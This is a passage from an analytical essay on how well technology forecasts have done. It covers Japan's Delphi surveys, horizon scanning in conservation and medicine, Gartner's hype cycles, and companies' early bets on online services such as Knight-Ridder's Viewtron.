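Based on the same judgements, 10% of the fifth survey's topics had come true if only full realisation counts, and 68% if partial realisation counts too. The choice of rule also changes how the surveys rank, with the first survey coming top under the stricter rule and bottom under the looser one.

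Much therefore depends on what "partly" means. In 2009 it covered topics where some of the contents had come true, and topics that had come true from some points of view but not others. A later assessment also included topics that had happened to some extent but were too vaguely worded to judge properly, so a forecast could earn credit because it was vague.

Measured accuracy also depends on who judges it. In 1994, judges found that 84% of the second survey's topics had come true at least in part. Cuhls reports that judges in a later assessment put the figure for the same survey at 68%. Technologies that have been achieved are rarely lost, so the later judges were probably stricter.

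Neither figure is much use for judging timing. The judges in 2009 did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A topic that the panel forecast for 1985 but that arrived in 2008 counts as a success. The 70% figure addresses little more than the first of the five tests for anticipating a discontinuity, which is whether the panel named the change.

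Some of this is unfair to the panels, because many of the fifth survey's topics were not due by 2009, and Yokoo notes that the share of full successes rises as the years pass. The organisers also sometimes listed technologies that were alternatives to each other, so a perfect score was never possible.

The reason full realisation fell from 28% to 10% is less clear. The Institute for Future Engineering points to a change in the mix of topics. Later surveys had more topics about scientific explanations or the widespread use of a technology. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering and is hard to judge, so judges often chose "partly". But these two kinds of topic together grew only from 20% of the first survey to 33% of the fifth. Even if every extra topic had replaced one that was certain to be fully realised, the change would explain only 13 of the 18 percentage points. The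 easier topics may also have run out.

*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), a newer assessment from the same institute, used a more careful procedure. It scored 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, along with 147 from the fifth that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. Staff first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts, and settled those that remained in meetings and interviews. As before, about 70% of topics were judged fully or partially realised. The exercise fed into NISTEP's own report, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023).

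### Late, early and overtaken

The panels' forecasts were much more accurate in some fields than in others. Forecasts about health, life science and the environment often came true at least in part, and a high share of those about information technology came true in full. Forecasts about transport and energy did badly, and cost was a frequent obstacle. In medicine, technical difficulty accounted for more than three quarters of the failures.

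Some forecast dates moved back as fast as time passed. In 1977 the panel expected a practical way to stop cancer spreading through the body by 1993. By 1987 the forecast was 2002 or 2005, and by 1992 it was 2007 or 2011, so the breakthrough was fifteen to twenty years away in each of these early surveys. The ninth survey, published in 2010, forecast the technique for 2023 and its general use in clinics for 2032.

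There are two dates because the organisers put the same topic to two panels, one in medicine and one in life science. Both panels were wrong by much more than the three or four years between their dates, so their agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy.

In other cases, a different technology delivered roughly what the panel had foreseen. The 1992 panel expected cars to navigate with optical-fibre gyrocompasses by 2004, but drivers got navigation from satellites and cheaper sensors instead. The 1987 panel expected optical cards holding more than 10 gigabits to be in wide use by 1997, for uses including digital books, but readers ended up with flash memory. Judges blamed a rival technology most often in electronics and communications, and gave it as the reason for around 30% of failures in the fourth and fifth surveys.

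The fourth and fifth surveys asked about large solar cells made of amorphous silicon, a thin-film material, that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. The fourth survey's panel expected them by 1998, and the fifth's by 2004. Amorphous silicon never reached that efficiency, but the older crystalline silicon did, and ordinary solar panels now exceed 20%. The ninth survey no longer specified the material. A company that had built an amorphous silicon factory because of the earlier forecasts would have lost its money, even though efficient solar panels arrived.

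In life science, by contrast, many advances came earlier than forecast. The 1992 panel expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but by the end of 2009 judges had marked 29 of them as at least partly realised. Across all fields, Yokoo lists thirteen topics that arrived more than five years ahead of forecast. Nine were in life science or health, including a direct connection between a brain and a computer (forecast for 2020) and gene therapy for many inherited diseases (forecast for 2016).

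But the judges marked all thirteen as only partly realised. One was an explanation of how individuals age and its use in anti-ageing therapy. Calling that even partly realised in 2009 was generous. The early arrivals probably reflect real pessimism about biology on the panel, though the lenient scoring exaggerates it.

The errors therefore ran in both directions, as they did in a broader comparison of forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when it would happen.

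### The transport forecasts

*Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues, 2026) examined transport, one of the survey's weakest fields. It scored 647 observations on 167 topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys, ranging from high-speed rail to self-driving vehicles. Only about 25% of the forecasts were accurate, and aviation and rail did worst, according to a summary by the researchers' university, *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*.

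The topics come from the same three surveys as the 2023 assessment, which found that about 70% had come true. The choice of field explains part of the gap between 70% and 25%, and the scoring probably explains the rest. The university says the 25% means that three forecasts in four did not come true, but accuracy also differed between the two rounds of the survey. Whether a technology exists today cannot depend on the survey round, so the researchers probably also took the forecast dates into account.

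Their most useful finding was that forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle of their development, when engineers were first putting them to practical use or making the first improvements. Forecasts were much more accurate for technologies still in research and for those already spreading, so accuracy did not improve steadily as a technology got closer to the market.

Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that technologies at this middle stage often fail for economic reasons, and that experts find it hard to predict which of several similar solutions will sell. His example is battery cars outselling hydrogen cars, which Shell's planners also failed to anticipate in 2001.

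This weakness is unfortunate for companies because they tend to make their big decisions about factories and acquisitions after a technology leaves the laboratory but before it starts to spread. A wrong forecast usually costs them little while the technology is still in the laboratory, and once it is spreading everybody can see it.

### What the second round does

In the transport study, accuracy fell slightly from 26.4% in the first round to 23.4% in the second, although a second round is supposed to improve a panel's answers. Olesia Maibakh, another of the researchers, suggests that feedback pressures people to conform and suppresses unusual answers that might be right.

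A second round may do harm, but these figures are weak evidence that it does. If the 647 observations were split evenly between the rounds, the difference comes to about ten observations, which could easily be chance. The study also gives no reason to think that a second round helps, which is a problem for a method whose whole justification is the second round.

Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, examined how respondents changed their answers between rounds. In 2014, 4,309 experts answered the first round on 932 topics, and 1,933 of them answered the second. On when a technology would become technically possible, 85% of answers stayed the same, 11% moved towards the most common answer and about 5% moved away from it. On most other questions, around 95% stayed the same. The median date moved later in about a fifth of topics, typically by two or three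 years, and the spread of dates narrowed in about half.

They also found a larger difference between people who dropped out after the first round and those who stayed than between the two rounds. Who responds may therefore affect the results more than holding a second round does.

The forecast dates were less precise than they look. Of 931 topics, 607 had a first-round median of 2020 or 2025 for technical feasibility. Technologies are no more likely to become feasible in years ending in 0 or 5 than in other years. Many respondents presumably meant something like "in five or ten years", which the questionnaire recorded as a specific year.

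Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, are more critical of repeated rounds. They examined five national surveys in Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia, and found that the second round shifted experts' ratings of importance in a consistent direction. In most cases it also increased the variance of their judgements, which the method is supposed to reduce.

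This seems to contradict Yokoo and Koshiba, but both findings may be right. They measured the gap between the first and third quartiles of the forecast dates, which ignores the outer half of the answers. Variance gives extreme answers a lot of weight, so a few stubborn people can raise it while the middle of the group moves closer to agreement.

### Do specialists do better?

Many respondents to these surveys have little expertise in the topics they are asked about. In the tenth survey, about 60% of respondents rated their own expertise on a topic as low, and only 10% to 20% rated it as high. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, concluded from the fifth survey that panels made up entirely of experts would be more reliable. But hardly any of that survey's forecasts had fallen due by 1997, so they could not have properly checked whether the experts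 were more accurate.

A forecast about cloning gives reason to doubt the panels' accuracy. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. In February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered, scientists in Scotland announced that they had produced a cloned sheep, Dolly. She was already seven months old, so she may well have been born before the experts finished the questionnaire.

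The panel's forecast was about seventeen years too late even if Dolly is excluded, because Japanese researchers had cloned calves from an adult cow by the end of 1998. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, so her birth arguably did not yet make cloning a technology.

The 1971 panel had done far better. It expected a way to produce identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and researchers in Hawaii reported cloned mice in 1998. The 1997 panel had another quarter of a century of biology to draw on, but this included a long run of failures. In 1984 the biologists James McGrath and Davor Solter had even concluded that cloning mammals by simple transfer of a cell nucleus was impossible. Knowing the field may have made experts too pessimistic. (It is only one case, and the 1971 panel may have been lucky.)

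### Why a median misses breaks

Yokoo uses cloning to illustrate how surveys that report the median can lose the opinion of a far-sighted minority, which makes them poor at predicting when a breakthrough will come.

A Delphi panel's median can hide what a few of its experts know. Calder Heating's panel of 24 experts first gave a median estimate of nineteen years for heat pumps to reach half of sales. Suppose that three of them had said eighteen years, then learned about a new compressor and changed their answers to three years. The median would not move. In the second round, those three would see that their answers were far from everyone else's, and one or two might decide that they had been rash.

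Ignoring outliers helps when progress is steady. If the cost of a component has fallen by about the same percentage every year, experts all extend that trend, some too steeply and others not steeply enough, and the median cancels much of the error. Before a discontinuity, nearly all of the experts who extend the trend are wrong in the same direction, so no method of averaging their answers can correct the error.

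High-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, are a second example. A few months before their discovery in 1986, some respondents to the Japanese survey suggested in comments that a breakthrough might come early, but the median could not reflect this. Yokoo and Koshiba mention the case to explain why NISTEP based its main analysis of the tenth survey on the first-round answers, before opinions could converge.

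The change is sensible, but a minority is much easier to admire once it has turned out to be right. In any large survey, somebody expects almost everything to happen soon. The majority could also be far too hopeful about the same field. The fifth survey's median forecast was that industrial products would make extensive use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008. None of these studies counts how often minorities were wrong, so they can't show how much weight minority views deserve. Until one does, it seems reasonable to report the whole spread of answers, with the reasons for the extreme ones, and to investigate unusual answers.

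Panels also choose their own questions. In the Japanese surveys, experts in each field choose the topics, so a technology that none of them thought of never counts as a miss. The 70% figure is the share of listed developments that at least partly happened. Nobody has calculated the share of important developments that were listed, which a company worried about surprise would want to know.

The lists were broad, and all five early surveys included topics on services delivered over a network. But inclusion in a list of 1,149 topics, like inclusion among Calder's 120 cards, does little to single out a topic. The experts' ratings of importance help somewhat, since topics with low ratings generally came true less often, though Yokoo notes exceptions, particularly in information technology.

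### The defence of panels that are often wrong

Kerstin Cuhls works on foresight at the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, which was NISTEP's partner for the fifth and sixth surveys. She calls direct evaluation of the predictions "nonsense" because, in her view, the surveys exist to get technologies discussed, so that people can help the desirable ones along and stop the others. By that standard, a survey succeeds if a government dislikes a forecast and withdraws its support for the technology, even though the forecast then fails.

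NISTEP has made a similar case, arguing that the survey makes scientists think regularly and in detail about where their fields are going, brings outside knowledge into government, and lets people reach a consensus in writing without having to confront each other.

Cuhls gives a good example of Delphi results influencing industry. In 1972, Japanese ministries used them to give companies a clear signal to bet on the fax machine, and Japanese companies later dominated the world market for it. Such influence makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. If ministries push the technologies that panels predict, some forecasts came true because of policy, and a company that uses the same method without ministry support should expect lower accuracy.

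The defence is weaker for companies in another way. A government can often change what happens to a technology in its own country. Calder can prepare for the cheap heat pump but probably can't prevent it, so it has more reason than a government to care whether the forecast date is right.

If the main benefit of Delphi surveys is shared understanding, that also needs evidence, and the evidence Cuhls reports is discouraging. By the tenth survey, policymakers were no longer convinced that Japan needed the surveys, since information about technology was available everywhere. One criticism in an evaluation submitted to the government's science council was that policymakers did not know about the foresight work at all.

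## Do PESTLE scans and other horizon scans detect technological breaks?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that collects companies' PESTLE scans and checks them against the technological discontinuities that followed. Washida and Yahata (2020), in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, noted that no one had comprehensively compared foresight methods by predictive value.

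Most of the studies that Choo reviewed compare scanning with profits, growth or share prices. A company can do well on all of these for twenty years without facing a technological discontinuity, so these measures are weak evidence of whether scanning detects one. Companies also seldom record the signals they discard. Even medicine still has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners find, select and rank new technologies, according to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026).

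The remaining evidence is indirect, and the best of it comes from conservation and medicine.

### Six lists and one break

Burt, Wright and colleagues (2006), in *The role of scenario planning in exploring the environment*, reviewed the main studies and strategy textbooks on analysing a company's surroundings and concluded that they gave managers no clear guidance. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin, two of whom worked on that review, made a more detailed case against PESTLE in *Teaching scenario planning*. They argued that a team that fills in the headings one by one mostly writes down general things that everyone in the room already knows. The separate lists also hide how a change under one heading can set off changes under the others. If a technological break comes from such a chain, the team can list every part of it and still miss the break.

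Electric cars in China are a good example. In 2013 a European carmaker could have filed falling battery prices under technological, Chinese subsidies under political and urban smog under environmental. Shanghai auctioned licence plates for petrol cars but gave them away with electric ones, which was legal. Millions of families were buying their first car and had no loyalty to any engine, which was social. None of this looked alarming alone, because batteries were expensive and the subsidies had produced few sales. But the subsidies and free plates created a market, the market let Chinese battery makers build at scale, and scale cut the price. By July 2024, plug-in cars made up more than half of new car sales in China. Foreign brands' share of the market fell from about 60% in 2020 to about 35% in 2024. (It is easy to pick out the right five cards now.)

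The evidence for the critique of PESTLE comes mainly from classrooms. Wright, Cairns and Goodwin draw on Frances O'Brien's review of 15 years of scenario teaching at Warwick Business School, which involved more than 1,000 participants. Those who used the PESTLE headings kept choosing exchange rates, interest rates and the state of the British economy, along with whatever was in the news. Engineers at a boiler maker, for example, might well do better than business students at identifying technological change.

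Wright and colleagues recommend an extra step, which is to group factors linked by cause or sequence, whatever heading they came from. In one exercise, six students put 81 factors on a wall and spent about an hour moving them into eight clusters. Each factor had to connect by arrows to the others in its cluster.

This seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether teams that cluster their cards catch more breaks than teams that only sort them. The critics also teach and practise scenario planning, the remedy they propose. They concede that the headings can prompt an economist to think about technology, or an engineer about politics. So the critique is probably right about how teams sort their cards, but that is easy to fix. It matters more whether anyone writes a card about the new technology at all. Choo reports that companies concentrate their scanning on customers, competitors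 and suppliers, and a competence-destroying technology often starts elsewhere.

### Scanning departments and surprised executives

In the 1970s and 1980s, many large companies set up specialised scanning units. Charles Stubbart addressed whether they worked in *Are Environmental Scanning Units Effective?* (1982), and by 1986 researchers had reached conflicting answers. That year, Lenz and Engledow's *Environmental analysis units and strategic decision‐making* reported on ten corporations known for scanning well. Even these were still experimenting with where to put the unit. Units without a tight link to strategic planning were vulnerable, and three of the ten companies disbanded theirs soon after the study.

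That is evidence about whether the units survived. A company might close a unit because it found nothing useful, or because Ansoff's power filter blocked its findings.

Surveys of executives suggest that surprise is common, but nearly all these surveys come from firms with a commercial interest in the findings. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Early Warnings* (2004) reports a 2002 survey of more than 100 managers by the Fuld-Gilad-Herring Academy of Competitive Intelligence, which trains people to run early-warning systems. About 77% expected business risk to rise over the next two or three years, but only 2.6% had a formal early-warning process, and more than 37% had no systematic process at all. Leonard Fuld, one of the academy's founders, wrote in 2003 that about two-thirds of 140 corporate strategists admitted that as many as three important competitive events had surprised them in five years.

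More recent surveys found similar results. In February 2026 the Harris Poll surveyed more than 300 American business leaders for Crisis24, a risk-management firm. ASIS International's *Business Leaders Are Overconfident in Their Organizations' Readiness for Disruptions* reports that all of them called their organisation proactive about crisis planning, but 93% admitted that it had missed red flags. About 48% agreed that market shifts and outside pressures often surprised their leadership team. The executive-search firm Stanton Chase surveyed 112 senior executives about geopolitics for *The Rehearsal Gap* (2026), and 77% said their organisation had been taken by surprise in the past year.

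None of these surveys covers technology separately, and Stanton Chase's is about political shocks. The published figures also don't compare companies that scan with companies that don't, so they can't show whether scanning reduces surprise. The most useful figure may be Crisis24's finding that 67% of leaders had plenty of data but struggled to turn it into anything they could act on.

### Fifteen conservation topics, ten years on

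In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union soon adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm. Bill Sutherland, a conservation scientist, thought they could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019, *Conservation issues on the horizon*). In 2009 he and his colleagues ran the first global horizon scan for conservation and picked 15 little-known topics.

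Ten years later, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, traced each topic through scientific papers and news coverage. They judged that five had become prominent and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

Eleven out of fifteen is a good record for topics that few people had heard of. But some of the people who scored the scan had also run it, and papers and news stories measure attention better than effects. Synthetic meat is in the top group, yet meat grown from cells was not on sale anywhere in early 2019. Singapore approved the first sale in December 2020. A meat company that used this scan would have learned early about a topic that would be widely discussed, but the technology may still not have disrupted its business.

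The review also covers only the 15 chosen topics, so it does not show how many developments the scan missed. The organisers' experience suggests where those misses might be. Sutherland and Ockendon write that they have particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. They have also found that specific topics, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic, tend to do better than vague ones, which are hard to respond to.

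### Hits, misses and false alarms in medicine

Health services scan for new drugs and devices because they have to pay for them. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) tested Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre the way doctors test a diagnostic kit. They compared the centre's predictions about which technologies would have a large impact with experts' opinions three to five years later.

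The published percentages fit a sample of about 120 technologies, seven of which later became important. The counts below are reconstructed from those percentages and their margins of error.

| | Large impact | No large impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted a large impact | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Centre did not | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 7 | 113 | 120 |

The scanners flagged five of the seven important technologies, a sensitivity of 71%, and correctly passed over 82 of the 113 unimportant ones, a specificity of 73%. But only five of their 36 warnings, or 14%, were correct, as happens when the thing sought is rare. There were so many unimportant technologies that wrongly flagging about a quarter of them produced six false alarms for every hit.

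Still, a flagged technology was about six times as likely to matter as an unflagged one. Flagging 36 of the 120 technologies at random would catch two of the seven important ones on average, and five or more about one time in forty. With only seven important cases, though, the true sensitivity could be anywhere between 36% and 92%.

Simpson and colleagues add that the system exists partly to help control the spread of new technologies, so a good warning may prevent the predicted impact and then look like a false alarm. For companies, which rarely have this problem, it matters more that a technology the centre never noticed could not count as a miss, as in the Delphi surveys.

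Newer evaluations of health scans are less informative. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined 338 technologies that a Spanish programme identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the main sources, 31% later received a full official assessment, in each case three years after the scan identified them. Three years is a useful lead, but an official assessment does not prove that a technology changed anything, and the paper does not report how many important technologies the scan missed.

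In Singapore, a government agency identified 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023 and evaluated 20 of them in depth. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons*, report that 70% of the 20 belonged to fields on a Canadian agency's list of top trends. The two agencies agreed, as Japan's two panels on cancer did, but their agreement does not show that either was right.

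### A comparison that favoured scanning

Washida and Yahata compared horizon scanning with other methods of building scenarios. In May 2019 they showed 20 scenarios to 262 ordinary people in Japan and asked how far each had come true. On average, about 40% to 43% of respondents agreed that the scenarios built from horizon scans were accurate, compared with 25% to 31% for scenarios built in other ways.

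The comparison was unfair. Three of the rival scenarios came from a government technology roadmap that described Japan in about 2025, so respondents were scoring them six years early. One of the three described a Tokyo lined with robot-built skyscrapers more than a kilometre high. The scanning scenarios were mostly about society and included trends that are easy to agree with, such as growing polarisation and rising nationalism. Washida had also worked on one of the two scanning projects, and students at his university had produced the other.

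The same article shows how generously researchers can judge their own scans. In 2014 one of the two researchers collected reports about infected mosquitoes, syphilis and tuberculosis, along with four items about China's growing power. After Covid-19, they wrote that this activity had clearly foreseen the events of five years later. By that standard, any scan with one item about health and another about China would count as having foreseen the pandemic.

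### Gartner's hype cycles as a ready-made scan

Many companies buy their technology scans. The research firm Gartner has published its hype cycle for emerging technologies since 1995. The chart places each technology on a curve that climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment and rises again to a plateau of productive use. Gartner also estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau.

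For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies in the charts published since 2000. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as expected, and more than 50 appeared for only one year. *The Economist* looked at the record again in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

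Mullany also found important omissions, including virtualisation on ordinary servers, which lets one machine do the work of several and made cloud computing practical. Gartner publishes dozens of more specialised charts and may have covered virtualisation there, but a company that relied on Gartner's best-known one would not have seen it.

The chart is therefore a reasonable list of what the industry is talking about, but its curve, which is meant to show when a company should act, is much less reliable. A manager who trusts the curve will keep waiting for technologies in the trough to recover, including those that have failed for good.

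### Scanning by machine

Software can read far more patents, papers and news than Calder Heating's five scanners. There is little public evidence on whether it detects discontinuities, but researchers have tested it on the easier task of predicting which concepts scientists will study together for the first time. In 2023 the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network of about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers on artificial intelligence and tested ten methods of making these predictions. The best methods did much better than chance.

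This tests predictions against outcomes, which most vendors of scanning software do not do. But researchers connect thousands of pairs of ideas every year, and hardly any of the results displace an existing business. Software can certainly lengthen the list of possibilities, but a network built from existing concepts cannot include a concept that nobody has named yet.

### How long should the list be?

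A longer list catches more breaks, but each entry is less useful. If Calder's 120 cards follow the same pattern as the British medical technologies, and a proper investigation of one card costs £50,000, investigating the 36 flagged cards would cost £1.8 million and find five important changes, or £360,000 for each. Investigating the other 84 would cost £4.2 million and find the last two, or £2.1 million for each. That would still be worth the money if one of the two were the heat pump that ends the boiler business.

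On money alone, then, a company facing a possible discontinuity should tolerate many false alarms, but its managers' attention is scarcer than its money. A board that receives 120 warnings, 113 of them wrong, will stop reading them well before the heat pump arrives. At a conference on weak signals reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the management professor Sidney Winter compared companies with moths. Some moths can hear only the sonar of the bats that hunt them, and the sound triggers an evasive dive. Evolution tends to remove senses that don't lead to action. Companies collect information easily but find it harder to connect that information to a decision, which fits what happened to the scanning units that had no link to planning.

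One way around this is to keep the long list but devote few resources to most of it. In 2000 Visa worried that new internet payment services would displace the card companies. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, its intelligence team chose a few markers, including the services' advertising, merchant sign-ups and venture capital funding, and checked them every quarter. By early 2001 the threat looked much smaller, and Visa had avoided an expensive rush into the market.

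The article was promoting early-warning systems, and Visa may have had other reasons to hold back. A team that stopped tracking the threat in 2001 would also have looked right for only fifteen years, until India launched an instant-payment system in 2016. Brazil launched one in 2020, and hundreds of millions of people now use these systems to pay shops directly from a bank account, without a card.

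## Did companies see the internet coming?

By 1971 forecasters had described much of what people would later do online, and over the next 25 years several large companies spent heavily on the same ideas. Nearly all of them expected a single company to run the network and collect the money.

### Thirty services for the home

In 1970 the engineer Paul Baran surveyed a panel about thirty services that a two-way, high-capacity line might one day bring into the home. Baran had co-founded the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting organisation. He was also one of the inventors of packet switching, which the internet still uses to cut messages into small blocks that travel separately across a network.

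Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) reprints some of the descriptions. A subscriber would get a "dedicated newspaper" arranged to their preferences. Someone looking for a Japanese restaurant could see menus, prices and perhaps a table plan, and make a reservation. A "librarian computer" would help a reader browse, then quote a price for a book and send it by fax or slow video. The Institute's own tribute to Baran, *Forecasting the Internet*, adds online shopping and banking.

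This easily passes the first of the five tests, naming the change. But one reader of the Boing Boing post noticed that users in these descriptions only consume information and never produce any. The Institute now presents the work as a forecast of the internet, which overstates what it predicted, because most of these services could have run just as well on a cable television system with one large central computer.

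Baran was nearly right about when online services for the home would start, but they grew far more slowly than he expected. In *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), he estimated that the market would essentially start in 1980 and build up to $20 billion a year. CompuServe and The Source, the first big American online services for consumers, opened in 1979. His fuller report covered the years to 1990, when the equivalent of $20 billion, after inflation, was about $67 billion. Fewer than two million Americans subscribed to an online service that year. Even at $20 a month each, they would have spent less than $500 million, or under 1% of the forecast (if Baran meant the $20 billion as the total for 1990).

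Others had similar ideas. IBM's *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971), a confidential Delphi study of computing in 1985, has chapters on home terminals and "information utilities". In *The Home Information Terminal* (1971), the computer scientist John McCarthy described a keyboard and screen connected by telephone to a shared central computer, with access to all books, newspapers, catalogues and airline schedules. He began by remarking that visionaries had often proposed this, so naming the services took little foresight by 1971.

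In *On the Impact of the New Communications Media upon Social Values*, an essay from the early years of the Institute for the Future, Paul Baran wrote that "it takes only a limited imagination to visualize the new services." He expected that technology would rarely be the obstacle, and worried more about copyright law, telephone regulation and a lack of entrepreneurs. He also avoided giving dates.

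### Network services in the Japanese surveys

The Japanese government's Delphi surveys included network services from the start. Yokoo lists the topics and forecast years below.

| Survey | Topic | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Worldwide real-time reservations for transport and large hotels | 1980 | Airlines and travel agents had computer booking by about then; mass-market travel websites opened in 1996 |
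| 1971 | Direct access to overseas databanks | 1987 | Japanese subscribers could search American databases by the early 1980s |
| 1987 | Nationwide system for exchanging second-hand goods | 1994 | Yahoo opened its Japanese auction site in 1999 |
| 1987 | Electronic newspapers sent by broadcast, scrambled for non-subscribers | 2001 | Never caught on; people read news on the web |
| 1992 | Electronic library of text, pictures, films and television | 2005 | YouTube launched in 2005 |
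| 1992 | International ISDN network covering almost every country | 2004 | Never came; another technology replaced it |

The forecast dates were fairly accurate, though this depends on how one interprets the topics. The reservation forecast was about right if it meant bookings made by travel agents, but sixteen years too early if it meant bookings made by families at home.

The two forecasts that failed outright specified how a service would reach people. ISDN was a way for telephone companies to carry digital data over ordinary telephone lines, and the panel rated the worldwide version among its hundred most important topics. The web was already running when the panel answered in 1992. Within a few years people were reaching computers worldwide through the internet, and it hardly mattered whether their local line was ISDN. Readers did want electronic news, but they did not need a broadcaster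 to unscramble it for them. Judges still attributed the failure of electronic newspapers to low demand.

### Viewtron and the tablet newspaper

Videotex, which the British Post Office developed in the 1970s, was the first large-scale attempt to sell these services to the public. It sent pages of text and simple pictures from a central computer over a telephone line, usually to a television set.

Corporate scanners picked up videotex early. One was the Butler Cox Foundation, a research service that described itself as a set of "eyes and ears" for the systems departments of some of Europe's largest organisations (Butler Cox Foundation, 1982). The Foundation (1978) reported that the Post Office wanted more traffic on its telephone network and that television makers needed a new product because most homes would soon have a colour set. This explained why suppliers wanted videotex, but gave households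 no reason to pay for it.

Forecasters were confident about America as well. The median of six forecasts from the early and middle 1980s was that about 9 million American households would have videotex by 1990, but only about 1 million did. The consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton predicted a $10 billion market for home information by the mid-1990s, with electronic retailing worth another $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Poynter (2003). American online shopping did not reach $70 billion until about 2003.

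Newspaper publishers had the most to fear. Digital Riptide's *An oral history of the epic collision between journalism and digital technology* describes how news companies invested heavily, including Time Inc. and Knight-Ridder, one of the largest American newspaper groups. After a trial in the rich Miami suburb of Coral Gables, Knight-Ridder launched its Viewtron service in southern Florida in October 1983. AT&T supplied the $900 terminal, which could only connect to Viewtron and tied up both the telephone and the television. AT&T soon cut the price to $600, less than the terminal cost to make.

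Knight-Ridder's videotext service, Viewtron, attracted fewer than 3,000 customers in Florida, according to MIT Technology Review. Knight-Ridder then wrote software that let people connect with an ordinary personal computer, reduced the charges and offered the service nationally. Subscribers rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in Viewtron's last six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). But Viewtron employed 139 people and still made no profit, so Knight-Ridder closed it in March 1986. The company had spent more than $50 million, or about $2,500 for each subscriber it had at the end.

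Knight-Ridder had designed the service as an electronic newspaper with extras, but subscribers mostly used the e-mail and chat. An auction feature called Bidquick was also surprisingly popular, nine years before eBay.

Gateway, a rival service from the newspaper group Times Mirror, did no better. Its former editor recalled in the American Journalism Review that roughly 60% of subscribers left every month. When Times Mirror closed Gateway, analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service* thought videotex's time might never come.

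That spring, Knight-Ridder's president, James Batten, told investment analysts, "Sometimes pioneers get rewarded with arrows in the back." Most newspaper executives were delighted that videotex was failing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay*, because some people had predicted it would soon make newspapers obsolete. They had good evidence of the failure, and concluded that the threat to newspapers had gone away. American newspapers' revenue from classified advertising fell from about $20 billion in 2000 to less than $5 billion in 2012, as people moved their advertisements to websites.

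Knight-Ridder kept exploring new ways to deliver news, and in 1992 it opened a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, for Roger Fidler, a designer who had worked on Viewtron. Fidler believed that people would read newspapers on a thin, light tablet with a screen as clear as print. In 1994 his team made a video showing one. The tablet looked much like the iPad, which Apple launched in 2010, and its weight was about the same. But Fidler expected tablets around the end of the 1990s, and he imagined them displaying a complete edition, with the publisher's own advertisements beside its stories. Knight-Ridder closed the laboratory in 1995 as its newspapers moved onto the web.

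Knight-Ridder identified the change and acted on it twice, which is more than most companies do. Both times, its timing was wrong by ten years or more. Its more damaging mistake was about how the change would happen, because it expected to control both the news and the way people received it. In 2006, under pressure from shareholders, it sold itself to McClatchy, a smaller newspaper group.

### AT&T and Microsoft

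AT&T had several chances to own the open network. In the 1960s the US Air Force was interested in building Baran's packet-switched network, but AT&T's engineers would not help and, as Baran later recalled, insisted that it could not work. In the early 1970s the government asked whether AT&T would be interested in taking over ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, and AT&T declined. Yet AT&T was paying for advice from Baran, who is listed in IFTF's publications as an author of a special report for AT&T on the future of the telephone industry to 1985.

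In 1993 AT&T ran television advertisements that asked viewers whether they had ever borrowed a book from thousands of miles away, sent a fax from the beach or paid a road toll without slowing down. A narrator promised that they would, and that AT&T would bring it to them. Nearly all of the predictions came true, but AT&T was not the company that delivered them. In 1994 it opened PersonaLink, a messaging service that ran on AT&T's own central computers. It also bought Interchange, an online service for publishers. By the end of 1996 it had given up on both and was selling internet access for a flat monthly fee, like hundreds of smaller companies.

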